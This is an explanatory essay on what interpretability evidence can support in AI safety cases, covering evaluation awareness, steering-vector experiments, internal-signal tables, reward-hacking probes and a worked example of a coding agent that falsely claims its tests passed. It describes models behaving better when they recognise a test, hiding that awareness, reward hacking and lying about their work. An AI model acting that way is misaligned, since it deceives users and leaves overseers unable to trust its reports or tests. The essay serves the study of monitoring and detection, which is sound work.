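Moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong conclusion only if they don't all fail together. Suppose four tests each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. All four miss it less than 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 30% of the time if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. Evidence from inside a model is attractive because it may still reveal the danger when tests of behaviour fail.

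That evidence has not prevented surprises. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model and its safety tests.) The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which concerned how models behaved rather than what researchers found inside them.

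### What developers look for inside a model

The best-known example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with awareness of being tested. With the vector subtracted, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%.

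This is good evidence that the direction contributed to the model's good behaviour on the tests. The true rate may not be 8%, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the awareness. Subtracting any large vector can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so a reviewer should check the effect of subtracting random vectors of the same size.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used exploratory interpretability as a small part of its argument that its model could not undermine the alignment assessment. The other evidence included the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview had a separate section on analysis of the model's internals.

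*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that section, lists three methods. One used sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and selected the important ones by gradient attribution, which gives estimates that exact patching sometimes contradicts. Another used directions that represent emotions. Adding positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and adding negative ones made it take fewer. Few people would have predicted this from the labels.

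The third method translated activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description can be easy to believe but false. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.

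*Evaluation Awareness* gives the results for Mythos Preview, classified by turn of conversation in the behavioural audit:

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated in the output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Reading only the output would have missed most of the clear cases, but the internal method missed some too. The model stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the internal readings clearly showed it in only 0.3%. Although the output is an imperfect check, these misses are a reason not to treat 83.0% as the share of turns in which the model was unaware.

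Anthropic later adopted a stricter scoring rule. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures can't be compared with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, because a transcript can contain many turns and the scoring was different.

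Cheema fairly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A judge can connect a reading to a choice without anyone having tested whether changing the reading changes the choice. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the test, as Lindsey's team did, would measure the effect.

Developers can also use internal signals as alarms. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The researchers built probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect this signal while the model runs.

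Alarms of this kind could fit into the plan in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, which relies on sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections after release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same week, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside assessors could repeat a patching experiment with a different baseline instead of relying on the one the developer chose.

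### Matching the evidence to the claim

Most of these examples involve single features or directions, which are easier to establish than a full circuit. But the same few claims recur, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This component takes part | An effect in at least one order, larger than for random components | No effect in any combination |
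| This set suffices | A test that restores the whole set together | The behaviour fails to return |
| Removing this set removes the behaviour | A test that removes the whole set while possible backups are free to respond | The behaviour continues |
| Watching this component will catch the behaviour | High detection and few false alarms across varied inputs | The behaviour occurs without the signal |
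| There is no other route | A bound over all inputs and all combinations of other components | One working alternative |

Freezing backup components can help researchers find a component, but when they test whether removing a set of components eliminates the behaviour, they have to let the backups respond as they would in a deployed model. If a backup restores the behaviour, they have to add it to that set.

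Monitoring a component doesn't require dividing an effect among components, because a feature can reveal cheating without contributing to it. But the feature must still track cheating on new prompts and after further training.

Ruling out every other route is the hardest. Let Y be the model's preference for the unwanted answer, so that a positive value means the model gives it. If the developer removes a set S, the claim is that

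Y(x, z) < 0 for every prompt x and every combination of values z outside S

where x ranges over all the prompts the model might receive and z over all the values that the other components can take. An average can't establish this. If 999 combinations give −1 and one gives +3, the average is −0.996, but the model still has a way to produce the unwanted answer. Only a provable bound could, and nobody has yet made one tight enough to be useful for a large language model.

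### A reviewer examines a deception feature

Suppose a coding agent has not run the tests on its work. A user writes that the release depends on the tests and asks whether they passed. The agent falsely answers "Yes", but it truthfully answers "No" if the sentence about the release is removed. The prompt with that sentence is the clean prompt, and the prompt without it is the corrupted one. The logit difference is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, so a positive value means a false answer.

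The developer finds a feature, D, that is active on text about lying. Copying D's clean value into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −1.0 to 0.6, and the agent gives the false answer. The developer writes in the safety case that D drives the false answer and that suppressing D will make the agent honest.

The reviewer asks for the opposite experiment. Giving D its corrupted value in the clean run lowers the logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.4, so the agent still gives the false answer. A further search finds a group of features, P, that are active when a user hopes for good news. The developer then runs every combination, letting the rest of the model recompute:

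| Rest of the model runs on | Neither has its clean value | Only D does | Only P does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | −0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The reviewer accepts the claim that D takes part. Switching D to its clean value raises the logit difference by 0.6 to 2.4, depending on the prompt and on P, so D pushes towards the false answer in every order. But these runs don't show that D represents an intention to deceive. It might respond to any mention of unfinished work. The reviewer asks for D's activity on fiction about liars, honest admissions of unfinished work, and accidental errors, and removes the word "deception" until the results are available.

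The claim that **D suffices** is accepted in a narrow form. D alone makes the answer false when the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt. But D restores only 1.6 of the total effect of 4.0, and D and P together restore 2.4, or 60%. The developer can say that D is enough to change this answer, but not that D and P account for the whole behaviour.

The reviewer rejects the claim "**Removing D removes the behaviour**" because the logit difference is still 2.4 without D. Removing D and P together lowers it to −0.6 and makes the answer true. The joint loss is 3.6, twice the sum of the separate losses, so each largely compensates when the other is removed. The reviewer also asks how the altered agent answers when the tests did pass. If it still answers "No", the removal has only damaged its ability to say "Yes".

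The agent passes this check. The developer then removes D and P on 100 new prompts that the agent had answered falsely, and 91 answers become true. The reviewer accepts that removing both usually corrects the answer on prompts of this kind.

D's Shapley value would have been a poor guide to any of this. It is 1.23, or 31% of the total, when the three players are D, P and the prompt for the rest of the model. But removing D alone loses 15%, and adding it to the corrupted run gains 40%.

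**Watching D will catch false answers.** The developer sets an alarm threshold and tries it on 200 false answers. The alarm catches 98 of the 100 that concern software tests and 72 of the 100 on other subjects, or 85% overall. It also sounds on 1% of honest answers. If one answer in a thousand is false, then in a million answers the alarm would catch 850 of the 1,000 false ones and sound on 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be for false answers.

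The reviewer accepts D as a first filter before a closer check, and only on subjects the test covered. The developer must repeat the test after any further training, because the feature may then behave differently or the transcoder may no longer fit the model.

The nine answers that stayed false refute the claim that the agent has no other way to produce the false answer. Even 100 corrections out of 100 would have been weak evidence for that claim. With no failures in 100 random prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level, and prompts of another kind could fail far more often.

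The word "drives" in the original sentence combined several of these claims. The corrected version is that D pushes towards the false answer on the tested prompts, removing D and P together usually corrects the answer, and D can flag many false answers for further checks. A safety case could use this as one layer of protection, but not to justify removing the others.

### What the developer should report

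A reviewer can only make these judgements if the developer states how the experiment worked. For the invented case, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Values from the same prompt without the sentence about the release |
| Direction | D adds 1.6 when copied into the corrupted run and loses 0.6 when removed from the clean run |
| Units | D is one transcoder feature and P is a group of 14; effects are in logits, "Yes" minus "No" |
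| Frozen parts | None; attention, normalisation and later layers all recompute |
| Range over orders | D contributes 0.6 to 2.4 out of 4.0 |
| Joint effects | Removing D and P loses 3.6; restoring both gains 2.4 |
| Resampling | In 100 repeated searches, D appears in 94 and the same 14 features of P in 22 |

The last row would change how the reviewer reads the claim about P. D is a stable finding, but the exact membership of P is not, so the developer should repeat the joint removal with the alternative versions of P. If removing any of the versions has a similar effect, the claim can refer to a loosely defined group. If only one version has that effect, the 91% may depend on having found the right 14 features for these prompts.

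A developer could make D look minor by reporting only its removal, or decisive by reporting only the first experiment. Barez and colleagues count false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the main risks of using interpretability for safety, and selective reporting can easily create it.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

The reviewer accepted several claims without knowing which circuit the agent "really" uses, which some researchers would find unsatisfactory. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail incompatible if they name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If both explanations pass every test, researchers cannot use the tests to choose between them.

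The study that counted circuits in small XOR networks also tested explanations in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The test swaps an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then checks whether the outputs still agree. The study tried only two candidate algorithms on one network, and both agreed with it perfectly, each in several places.

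Philosophers of science often defend having several explanations of one thing because they can answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this defense and fixed the question and the level of detail, so their explanations do compete. They also note that people prefer a single coherent account. That preference doesn't make uniqueness necessary, but it may lead people to stop looking once they find an explanation that works.

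The case for requiring a unique explanation is strongest when a developer uses the explanation to predict behaviour beyond the tested prompts. One account of the coding agent might be that it answers falsely when the user hopes for good news, and another that it does so when the truth would cause more work. Both could fit every tested prompt but lead to different predictions for a user who hopes to hear that the code failed its tests. Anyone who wants to predict that case, or to say why the agent lied, has to know which account is right.

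Nanda's team holds that researchers can make progress without complete understanding. They propose grounding research in proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and give measurable feedback, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. They argue partly from experience. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but they think they learned far more from practical tests, some of which were disappointing. For example, they expected classifiers built on a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false.

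In an interview with Wiblin in July 2025, Nanda said that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time would be useful alongside other methods. But he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

This approach suits most of the claims about D. An experiment can show whether the feature has an effect, whether removing a set corrects the answer and whether an alarm works, and none of these claims requires a unique circuit. The approach can't support the claim that no other route exists, and Nanda doesn't suggest that it can.

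*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that success on the proxy task tends to become the only measure. Interpretability methods then have to outperform methods that need fewer resources and ignore the model's internals, and work that would have improved understanding gets dropped. It also criticises natural-language descriptions of activations, because nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that produced it, and the description may be invented. The objection has some force for safety, since a proxy task only covers dangers that someone thought to include. But an explanation that nobody has tested on a task covers none, so the objection supports broadening the tests more than abandoning them.

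Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat interactions as findings in their own right, which lets a developer learn about the mechanism without claiming to have found a unique one. In the example, a developer can tell from the two figures for D, 1.6 and 0.6, that something else can produce much of D's effect, and needs to know this before relying on D's removal. Searching for the cause led to P and to a removal that usually worked.

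Interaction terms can therefore strengthen claims about whether a circuit takes part in a behavior, whether it is enough to produce that behavior, and what removing it does. But they provide no evidence that an alarm will work on new subjects. Even a complete list of these terms for one pair of prompts leaves other prompts untested.

Even a unique explanation would not close that last gap, because the agent could have exactly one circuit for false answers about tests and a different one for false answers about money. A proof that no route exists would not need a unique explanation, because it would cover every circuit. Uniqueness matters most for statements about why a model behaves as it does and for predictions that go beyond the tests. A claim doesn't need a unique explanation if the developer can test it directly on the prompts it covers.
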